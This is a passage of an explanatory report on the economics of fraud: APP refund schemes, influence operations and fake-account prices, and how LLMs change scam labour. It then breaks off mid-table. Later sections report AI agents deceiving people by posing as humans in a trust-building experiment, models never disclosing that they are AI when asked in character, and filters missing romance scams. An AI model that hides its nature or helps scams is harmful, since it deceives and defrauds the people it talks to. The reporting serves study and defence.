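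This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, so a low rejection rate may mean only that banks have stopped trying to prove it. More importantly, just 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. Carelessness may increase as more people learn about the rule. On the other hand, a refund does not make up for the distress of being scammed, which most people would presumably still rather avoid.

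The second worry is that banks will hold up legitimate payments. Frontier found more checks and delays, mainly on risky-looking payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or abroad. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, but Frontier did not estimate how many legitimate payments banks stopped or what the delays cost, so the worry remains largely untested. The burden on companies is also uneven. Most companies' refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one company's rose by 2.6%.

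Frontier found that the industry's refund bill stayed about the same under the scheme, because losses fell while the share that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator's figure of 88% is higher because it excludes claims that banks consider ineligible. Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism", but the bill would have gone up if the scheme did nothing but refund victims.

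### Platforms and phone companies

Banks have a stronger complaint that only the payment industry has to refund victims, even though 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and 17% through phone networks. The online cases tend to be small and accounted for 32% of losses, while those that began through phone networks accounted for 28%. These shares are based on victims' accounts, and where the scam began is unknown for about a quarter of losses.

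A platform may also earn money from the fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal Meta documents had projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Platforms could evidently catch more fraudulent adverts than they do. In a trial with one major platform, sharing the banks' intelligence increased detection by 30%.

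Three other systems involve companies besides banks, each in a different way. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets specific duties for banks and phone companies. For example, banks must wait 12 hours before allowing risky transactions from a newly activated security token, and phone companies must block texts that misuse registered names. If a bank has failed in a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company has not, the phone company pays. If both have met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

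Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies in government-designated industries, starting with banks, phone companies and digital platforms, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A company that fails to do so can be fined more than A$50 million and may have to compensate victims, but victims don't get an automatic refund.

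In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules. A bank will have to refund customers who were tricked by somebody posing as the bank. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, the bank can recover the money from the platform.

| System | Who pays the victim's loss | Main losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 |
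| Singapore | Bank or phone company that failed in a duty, otherwise the customer | Phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorize |
| Australia | Bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties | Scams in general, case by case |
| European Union | Bank, which may recover the money from a platform | Impersonation of the customer's bank |

Only Britain has produced loss figures that allow a before-and-after comparison. Scams in Singapore fell in the first year of its framework, but the framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, including those in investment and romance scams. These payments account for most of the country's scam losses. Singapore's police also gained the power in July 2025 to restrict the bank accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed.

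The designs differ most in the incentives they create. Under Singapore's rules, a company that has completed its checklist gains nothing by doing more, but it knows exactly what the law requires. Britain's rule gives banks a reason to try anything that works, because they pay even when they have done nothing wrong. The EU's rule gives platforms a reason to act on reports, but a platform that doesn't look for fraud may be able to say that it didn't know. Australia's broader duty to detect scams avoids that problem but leads to arguments over what counts as reasonable.

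Britain may still extend the obligation. UK Finance wants platforms and phone companies to contribute money, and the Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to reach victims.

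## Fake accounts and influence operations, 2013–2026

Britain's refund rule works because a scam ends in a payment, but covert political campaigns rarely involve payments from their audience. An influence operation is an organized effort to shift opinion or behavior while hiding who is behind it. Social media made these operations much cheaper because anyone could post for free under an invented name.

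Posting is free, but a post isn't sent to a particular address as an email is, so it may reach a million people or nobody. The cost of reaching people therefore depends on the audience an operation's accounts have built.

### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented operation of the period before AI was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose businesses held Russian government contracts. It started work in 2013, first targeting Russians and Ukrainians and later Americans. Documents that hackers leaked in 2014 showed about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month, according to Meduza (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), puts the budget at more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016.

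That money paid for campaigns in several countries, including Russia. More than 80 employees worked on the American project in July 2016. If spending was proportional to staff, and the agency employed between 500 and 1,000 people, the American project cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a month.

Most of this money paid for people to write online. Marat Burkhard spent two months in a department that commented on Russian city forums. He told RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments per 12-hour shift, each at least 200 characters. He earned 45,000 rubles a month for working two days on and two days off. The quota came to about 2,000 comments a month, at 22 rubles (39 cents) each, more than the cheapest advertising letters cost to send. Burkhard worked in a team of three. One person criticized the government, and the other two answered him, one with a picture and one with a link. They repeated the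 exchange on 35 forums, though Burkhard doubted that real people read any of it.

Staff on the American project had to pass as Americans. They worked shifts that matched US time zones, consulted lists of US holidays and sometimes used stolen identities. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, analyzed data that the platforms had given to a Senate committee.

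| Platform | Accounts or pages | Posts | Engagements (likes, shares, comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,841 | 10.4 million, of which 6 million original | 73 million, on original posts |
| Instagram | 133 | 116,000 | 187 million |
| Facebook | 81 | 61,500 | 77 million |

Instagram posts drew about 1,600 engagements each on average, Facebook posts about 1,250, and original tweets 12. DiResta and colleagues note that some of the Instagram activity may have come from paid clicking services. Even so, a few hundred pages and accounts with real followings got far more response than millions of tweets. The agency had spent years building those followings and paid thousands of dollars a month for adverts to promote its pages.

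### Did the Russian tweets change votes?

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's posts, but that figure is weak evidence of influence. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for an effect on opinions and votes. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and the polling company YouGov asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers also collected the tweets that could have appeared in each person's feed and identified those from the agency's accounts, but they could not tell which tweets people read.

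One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's tweets, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 of these tweets a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organizations. More than half of respondents saw none in a typical week. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the tweets mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

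The survey asked about eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the two candidates stood. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April with their answers before the election. People with more exposure did not shift toward Trump's positions or see the candidates as further apart. Statistical tests ruled out more than a small relationship for 17 of the 18 outcomes.

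The estimate for votes was also close to zero. Exposure was associated with a 0.18-point decrease in voting for Trump, with a 90% range from a decrease of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. This range applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, an increase of 0.78 points among them would have switched about 0.16% of all votes. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin would have moved by about a third of a point. Trump's narrowest wins were in Michigan, by about 0.2 points, and in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, by 0.7 to 0.8 points. A third of a point is more than his lead in Michigan but less than half of his lead in either of the other two states, and he would still have won the election without Michigan.

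The study did not randomly assign people to see the tweets, so some other difference between respondents could have hidden an effect. The results depend heavily on a small group of very exposed people. The study covers only Twitter, where the agency's posts drew the least response, and leaves out the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. It also could not measure a broader loss of trust. The indictment lists distrust of the candidates and the political system among the agency's goals, and the alarm that followed the agency's exposure may have served that goal better than the tweets did.

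Eight months of the American project cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, based on the rough budget above. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the tweets, which comes to 2.5 to 5 cents a person before counting Facebook and Instagram. The agency's conversion rate was too close to zero to measure, so nobody can meaningfully estimate the cost per changed vote.

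### Eighteen million fake comments

Some campaigns can work without persuading the public, because officials count the messages they receive. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. More than 22 million public comments arrived, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of them in favor of repeal. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million and another 1.6 million came from a source investigators did not identify, so the two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments.

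The industry's group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment, on what was supposed to be real support. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details, to find consumers willing to sign a comment. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the request was to appear beside marketing offers ranging from discounted children's movies to free trials of male-enhancement products.

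Nearly every lead generator made up the responses instead. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, one copied the details of about 1.4 million people from records that hackers had stolen and posted online. One comment used the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years. A firm that copied names rather than paying to find willing people could keep most of its fee, because copying cost almost nothing.

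Six companies eventually paid penalties. The amounts for the last three come from Insurance Journal (2023).

| Company | Fake comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3,700,000 | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence | 250,000 | $550,000 | $2.20 |
| React2Media | 329,000 | $150,000 | 46 cents |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient | 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
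| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

Together they paid about $5 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The deterrent is weaker than that suggests, because the last settlements came six years after the comments, and several of the companies had also fabricated messages for other campaigns, which lowered the true penalty per message. The broadband companies paid nothing because the attorney general found no evidence that they knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs. Making buyers liable for fake comments would have given them a reason to check, much as Britain's refund rule gave banks a reason to look for mule accounts.

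Nobody has shown that the comments affected the FCC's decision to repeal the rules. The industry's documents describe a more modest aim of giving the agency's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for what he already wanted to do.

### The price of a fake account

The FCC accepted a comment from anyone who typed in a name and address. Social media platforms usually ask for a phone number as well, and send it a code that the new user has to enter. Vendors with SIM farms, like those scammers use to send texts, will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) tracks these fees in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

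The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index uses prices that vendors advertise openly. The researchers found 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate the index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for TikTok, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

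Advertised prices understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the first vendor, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the list price. Platforms can often recognize cheap virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

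The researchers also looked at prices on eight major platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can discuss an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

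The increases suggest that somebody was buying accounts for political use, but prices cannot show who the buyers were or what they did. The increases are also small in absolute terms. The price of a thousand WhatsApp accounts would rise from about $1,020 to $1,170, and the higher price is around 1% of what the Russian agency's American project cost each month.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. That explanation is reasonable, but a comparison between countries doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Russia provides a more direct test. After it banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed a ban on SIM farms in April 2025, and the index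 could show whether British prices rise once the ban is in force.

National rules of this kind protect messaging apps better than they protect open platforms. Japan can make a Japanese WhatsApp account expensive, but it cannot stop someone from using a cheap foreign account to post in Japanese on Facebook. Fast detection helps in both cases. A $1.02 WhatsApp account adds half a cent to the cost of each message if WhatsApp closes it after its user has messaged 200 strangers, and 5 cents if WhatsApp closes it after 20.

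### Five accounts on one phone number

When several fake accounts can share one phone number, requiring a number adds less to the cost of each account than a platform may assume. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference in *Identity Amortization*. Their term for the saving resembles amortized analysis in computer science, which spreads a cost over a series of operations.

The main example uses prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A vendor charged 14 cents for a code that verified one account. SIM cards cost between 14 and 42 cents each in bulk, and 58% of abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four others. Each account also needed its own email address and solved CAPTCHA, which together cost about 0.6 cents.

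| Cost per account | SIM card at 14 cents | SIM card at 42 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate code for each account | 14.6 cents | 14.6 cents |
| Five accounts on each SIM card | 3.4 cents | 9.0 cents |
| Overestimate if the platform ignores sharing | 4.3 times | 1.6 times |

Verified Google accounts sold for as little as 8.5 cents at the time. A seller who bought a separate code for every account would have lost money at that price, so sellers were probably sharing numbers across accounts or using a cheaper method, such as free internet phone numbers.

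The arithmetic also shows which countermeasures would work. Suppose SIM cards cost 42 cents. Raising the price of verification codes by one cent would not affect the operator of a SIM farm, because he does not buy codes. A limit of three accounts per number would raise his cost to 14 cents an account, the same as buying codes, and so remove the advantage of using one number for several accounts. If SIM cards cost 14 cents, only a limit of one account per number would do this. Such a limit would not affect most people, but it would cause trouble for families who share a phone and for people with good reasons to keep several accounts.

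The prices are old, and Maleki and colleagues could update only some of them. When they used the Cambridge index's figures for American and British codes but kept the old SIM prices, the overestimate ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 times. The calculation also makes the cautious assumption of five accounts per number and covers only one service. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge project, says one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the price of the card from popular apps and profit from the rest.

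Sharing a number is risky for the operator, because a platform that catches one account can check the others on that number and close them all. The saving therefore matters most for disposable accounts that click "like" or post spam. It isn't worth risking a convincing persona that took a year to build to save a few cents.

### The forecast of AI swarms

At American prices, a thousand accounts cost about $260. Running them convincingly used to require a building full of staff, but an LLM can write a 200-character comment for well under a cent, while each of Burkhard's cost 39 cents in wages. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that operators will use this saving to run malicious AI swarms as well as to post more comments. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in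 different voices, adjust to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

Platforms often catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike, for example by posting the same text within minutes of each other. AI agents that write in different styles and post at different times would avoid that mistake. They could also join a community, talk about its ordinary concerns for months and introduce politics gradually.

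Schroeder and colleagues consider false agreement the main danger. People reasonably give more weight to an opinion that ten strangers reach independently than to one that a single person repeats ten times, and a swarm could make one person's opinion look like the independent view of a thousand strangers. They also expect swarms to harass journalists and officials, plant material for chatbots to repeat, and test many messages and keep the ones that do best. They think the Russian agency's results partly reflect the cost and slow pace of human work.

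They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms design their feeds and enforce their rules. Swarms would also struggle, as every persuader does, to find out what works. An agent can count likes within minutes, but a like may well come from someone who already agreed. A swarm that optimized for likes could end up reaching mostly the most committed supporters of its own side, as the Russian tweets did.

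Simulations also cannot show whether influence operations persuade real people. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and compared the simulated public's views with and without the operators. They chose the rules for how a message changes a simulated person's views, and they say the results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

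### The case that content was never scarce

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. There was already far more false content online than anyone could read, and most people saw little of it because they followed mainstream sources and did not seek it out. The people who consume a lot of misinformation tend to want it, and crude fakes already gave them plenty, so more realistic ones add little. Personalized messages still have to reach the right person, and studies of targeted political adverts find modest benefits at best.

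The evidence from 2016 supports much of this. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposure that Eady and colleagues measured. If that holds for all 3,841 accounts in the Senate data, about 38 of them produced most of the exposure. Using AI to multiply the output of the other 3,800 would have achieved little. The successful accounts also relied on ordinary users, who passed on only what they liked. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came through these users' retweets.

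The argument is weaker where a campaign does not have to attract an audience. Officials who count comments will count fake ones even if nobody wants to read them, and a journalist can receive a thousand abusive replies without seeking them out. An account can also reach people by replying to a popular post, or write directly to one person and try to start a conversation. Simon and colleagues are mainly concerned with content that people choose to consume, while part of the swarm forecast concerns fake accounts that approach people who did not look for them.

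### What AI-assisted operations achieved

Real operations have used AI mostly to do familiar work faster. An early example was a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to run automated conversations. It promoted cryptocurrency sites rather than a political candidate, and it was discovered because some of the accounts posted a chatbot's standard refusals.

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that matched the forecast more closely. The service ran more than 100 political personas for several clients. It used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write comments and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts spread widely. Anthropic noted that the operators seemed to prefer long-term engagement to going viral, so the posts' limited spread does not prove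 that the operators failed.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 on a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, to create the appearance of a discussion. The operators also used it to draft staff performance reviews, so the operation evidently still employed people. OpenAI generally did not find that using AI got such operations more engagement. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta described 658 fake Facebook accounts aimed at Romania. Most of their comments got no reaction from real users.

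*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), which has the same lead author as the original forecast, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It does cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. People shown the articles in a survey experiment found them no less credible than the campaign's earlier ones. AI therefore saved the operator work, but neither result shows that more people read the articles.

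So far, the record fits the demand-side argument better than the more alarming versions of the forecast. AI has lowered the cost of producing posts and replies, but engagement has mostly stayed low. However, companies can report only the operations they catch, and both AI developers and platforms have an interest in saying they caught them early. Operators can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no AI company sees the instructions. Companies are most likely to miss swarms whose accounts pass as unconnected people.

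Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. AI would supply translation, variety and volume, while people would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms. Some of those people would be influencers, hired for their existing audiences, which cheap text and 26-cent accounts do not provide.

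## Human labour in scams and its automation, 2000–2026

A fraud that depends on conversation needs someone to write to each person who replies, whereas an influence operation can post without waiting for an answer. An advance-fee swindler might keep up the correspondence for weeks, inventing officials, documents and reasons for delay. This work kept such frauds small even after email made the first letter almost free. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites an estimate that one such fraud, in which a supposed friend stranded abroad asks for money, took in about $10 million a year worldwide, a twentieth of what Rao and Reiley estimate for spam.

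### Why write an implausible letter?

In 51% of the advance-fee letters in one online collection, the money was supposedly in Nigeria, and in another 34% it was in some other West African country. By 2011 the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed the country's name. Scammers invent the story, so they could just as easily claim to be from a country without that reputation. Herley argued in 2012 that the letters are profitable because they put most people off.

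Herley calls a person viable if pursuing them would end in a payment. A true positive is a viable person whom the scammer pursues, and a false positive is someone he pursues for nothing, such as a person who exchanges emails for a week and then becomes suspicious. The scammer cannot be sure in advance who is viable, so he uses an implausible letter to filter recipients. Most people who know about the scam, look it up or ask a relative will never reply, which leaves a small group who are unusually likely to pay. A more believable letter would bring in more replies and more victims, but the extra conversations would cost more than the extra victims paid.

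Let *δ* be the density of viable victims, meaning their share of the population. The scammer pursues a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of everyone else. His average profit per person in the population is

*δtv* − (1 − *δ*)*fh*

where *h* is the conversation cost and *v* is the gain from a victim after paying for that victim's conversation. Suppose he ranks people by how promising they look and works down the list. At first *t* rises quickly and *f* barely moves, because the best prospects are near the top. Farther down, he has to talk to more and more people for each victim he finds. Raising *f* by a small amount d*f* costs him (1 − *δ*)*h* d*f*, and the extra victims bring in *δv* d*t*. He should stop where the two are equal:

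d*t*/d*f* = ((1 − *δ*)/*δ*)(*h*/*v*)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots *t* against *f*. A steep slope means he should stop near the top of the list and ignore most viable victims, while a shallow one means he should keep going.

### From $20 to five cents a conversation

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and each victim is worth $1,000. If a conversation costs $20, the slope is 9,999 × 20/1,000, or about 200. The least promising person worth pursuing then has about a 2% chance of paying, 200 times the average person's chance. If AI cuts the cost to $0.05, the slope falls to about 0.5, and scammers can profitably pursue people who are only about half as likely to pay as the average person.

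How many people this adds depends on how well the scammer can judge who is viable. Herley's main example assumes that the scammer ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. Applying the curve from that example to a population of one million gives the following.

| | $20 conversation | $0.05 conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the most profitable point | 200 | 0.5 |
| Viable people pursued, out of 100 | 2.2 | 90 |
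| Other people pursued | 64 | 300,000 |
| Profit | $900 | $75,000 |

At $20 a conversation, about 98 of the 100 potential victims escape because finding them would cost too much. At five cents, the number of victims rises about 40-fold and the number of people pursued about 4,500-fold. The slope is then below one, so even pursuing everybody would be profitable. The scammer would earn about $50,000 that way, which is less than with light screening. At $20 a conversation, pursuing everybody would cost $20 million and bring in $100,000.

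An implausible letter makes no sense at the lower cost, because it drives away people who are well worth spending five cents on. The scammer should send a believable letter and screen the people who reply. Far more people who never pay would then waste time on him. If each of the 300,000 spent ten minutes on the conversation, at the $25 an hour that Rao and Reiley assume, they would together lose time worth about $1.25 million, nearly 17 times the scammer's profit.

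The change is much smaller if drawing each person into a conversation costs $5. The slope falls only from about 250 to about 50, and the number of victims per million rises sixfold, from 1.6 to about 10.

Cheap conversation also reduces the scammer's risk. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 to spend, at $20 an attempt, when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The scammer has about a 60% chance of going broke before he finds his first victim, so he has to be choosier than the formula suggests. At five cents each, the same money buys 200,000 attempts and about 200 victims. He can also learn from them to recognize others. Herley points out that this takes many examples, which a scammer cannot afford to collect when victims are rare.

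Scam-baiters, who feign interest to waste a swindler's time, would hinder scammers less if conversations were cheaper. If baiters added enough decoys to make viable victims ten times rarer, a scammer paying $20 per conversation would get about one-fortieth as many victims as before, even with his best response. He would still get more than half as many if each conversation cost five cents.

Herley's account is a model, and he had no scammer's records to test it against. Swindlers could have arrived at the same kind of letter by trial and error, copying whichever ones had made money. A writer on the security blog flyingpenguin objects that the argument is circular, and that victims often trust their own judgment even when friends and banks warn them. That is a fair criticism of the idea that victims are simply gullible people with nobody to advise them, but Herley's model doesn't depend on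 that idea. It requires only that a strange letter is more likely to discourage people who would never pay than people who would.

### The compounds

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia also made more people worth pursuing, by taking much more from each victim. Their scammers befriend or romance a stranger over weeks of messages, then recommend a fake investment. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recorded 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. With a gain that large, even a $1,000 conversation would give a slope of about 85, less than half the slope for the letter writer's $20 conversations.

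The groups also forced people to do the work. In August 2023 the UN Human Rights Office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were being made to carry out online scams. Many had answered advertisements for ordinary jobs. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023. These figures are rough because the compounds are secretive and some losses go unreported. Even the lower estimate of forced workers is hundreds of times the size of the Russian agency that tried to influence American voters.

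In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues give the best account of how the work is organized. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialized jobs. They also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Workers followed scripts and quotas under threat of violence, and managers kept them in debt by charging inflated prices, even billing one worker for "breathing seaside air".

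The fraud has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker. Low-level workers contact strangers, drop the unpromising ones and win the trust of the rest. Senior staff then take over and extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages. The technology was cheap by comparison; one survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200.

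Screening happens early, as Herley would expect, but after the opening message, which may be a friendly text apparently sent to a wrong number. Workers use the first few exchanges to find out about a person's job, family and interest in investing, and then the team decides whether to continue. The advance-fee letter had to screen people before anyone spent time on them, whereas here workers screen them through a short conversation before committing to a long one. Such openings were common before LLMs, so a believable message from a stranger is not in itself a sign that scammers have automated their work.

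### What scam workers use AI for

Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, from late 2024 onward, and every interviewee reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the model translate their own messages or make them sound like a wealthy professional's. Some compounds were testing ways for one worker to carry on several conversations at once. There were reports of automated first contact, but none of a system that built trust by itself or ran the whole fraud. The interviewees were not a random sample, and many reached the researchers through aid groups, so their answers don't show that every compound uses AI.

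Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to going further, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI model. The figure of five cents per conversation suits a short exchange, but a romance scam might take 40 replies a day for a month, with the model processing 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and earlier messages before each one. At $3 per million tokens, Anthropic's input price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that month would cost about $18. If a captive worker costs $500 a month to house, feed and guard, and handles 30 conversations, each costs about $17. Both sets of figures are guesses, but they make the insiders' claim believable at 2025 prices. With a model at a tenth of the price, the month would cost less than $2.

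The comparison also leaves out a disadvantage of using people. A worker who is busy with a poor prospect cannot talk to a better one, which is probably why the compounds screen so carefully even though they pay so little for labor. An operator using software can run another copy, and does not need a large building full of captives, which police can raid. Gressel and colleagues expect these advantages to lead operators to automate the first two stages and keep people for the last one. That stage is brief and brings in all the money, so operators would save little by automating it and could lose a great deal if the software made a mistake.

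AI companies report much the same pattern. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate fake job offers. That August, Anthropic reported on a chat service with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams and recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. The same month, WhatsApp said it had closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of the year. The AI companies' cases mostly involve people using a model as a writing assistant, but, as with influence operations, the companies can report only what they catch.

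### A week with an AI friend

To test whether software could build trust, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both well behind the models of late 2026. It paused before answering, made small spelling mistakes and kept notes on earlier days. The human partners received six hours of training, and both they and the agent followed an agenda based on scammers' methods. The conversations stayed platonic. The ethics board that approved the deception required the researchers to reveal it afterward.

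On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI (*p* = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described the AI as a very good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive".

The experiment had 22 people who completed it, so the difference in compliance is about six people. If everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. If one person agreed to the human's request but refused the AI's, the *p*-value rises to about 0.07. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff doing the study as part of their regular duties, and scam workers with months of practice and a quota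 to meet might do better.

The result for trust is stronger, and it undermines the claim that scammers need people because software cannot seem warm. But installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending a stranger one's savings. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment did not measure how many people would answer an AI's first message or keep talking to it without being asked.

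After the experiment, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly picked which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because several volunteers had had doubts at the time but accepted the AI's excuses. The result also suggests that a warning might help, since people did much better once they knew that one partner was an AI.

The existing safeguards did not help. The researchers asked three leading models playing a human character whether they were AI, 100 times each, and no response disclosed it. Three widely used content filters correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance scams, although one caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams. The tax scams contained threats and demands for money, whereas a romance scam looks like two people getting to know each other until somebody mentions an investment. In a scam compound, a different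 person does that.

### Phishing experiments

Phishing messages try to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password, so they need no conversation. The main work is researching each target, though Herley accepts that tailored messages may succeed far more often than generic ones.

AI has removed most of that work. In a 2023 IBM test, an AI took about five minutes to produce a phishing email, while the company's specialists took about 16 hours. The specialists' email did slightly better, with 14% of recipients clicking compared with 11% for the AI's. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported a test on 101 volunteers. An AI system searched for public information about each person and wrote the message without human help. The click rate was 54% for both the AI's emails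 and those written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails.

These rates are probably higher than a criminal would get, because the volunteers had signed up for a study and the messages did not have to get past an email provider's filters. When Heiding and Reuters tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked. A click is also worth much less than a payment. Still, an increase from 12% to 54% means about 4.5 times as many responses from the same number of messages. AI can therefore reduce the cost of getting attention as well as the cost of conversation, at least where a target has left enough information online.

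### Are cheaper conversations behind the rise in US losses?

Americans and others reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints rose 17% to just over a million, based on the 2024 total in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up from about $12.5 billion. The two totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Full-year figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

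The FBI tagged 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as involving AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Only $19 million of the $929 million lost to romance scams was tagged, although AI conversation might be expected to matter most there. The true amounts are probably higher, since victims who don't realize they were talking to a machine won't report it. Gressel and colleagues' interviews also suggest that a large share of romance scams now involve some AI-written text. But the tag also covers fake celebrity videos and cloned voices, so it doesn't measure automated conversation.

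Herley's model implies that if conversation now costs scammers less, they should pursue more people, including some who have less to lose. Scams that depend on conversation should therefore grow faster than other crimes, and their average loss should tend to fall. The FBI's figures allow a rough check of both predictions.

| Type of complaint | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
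|---|---|---|---|---|---|
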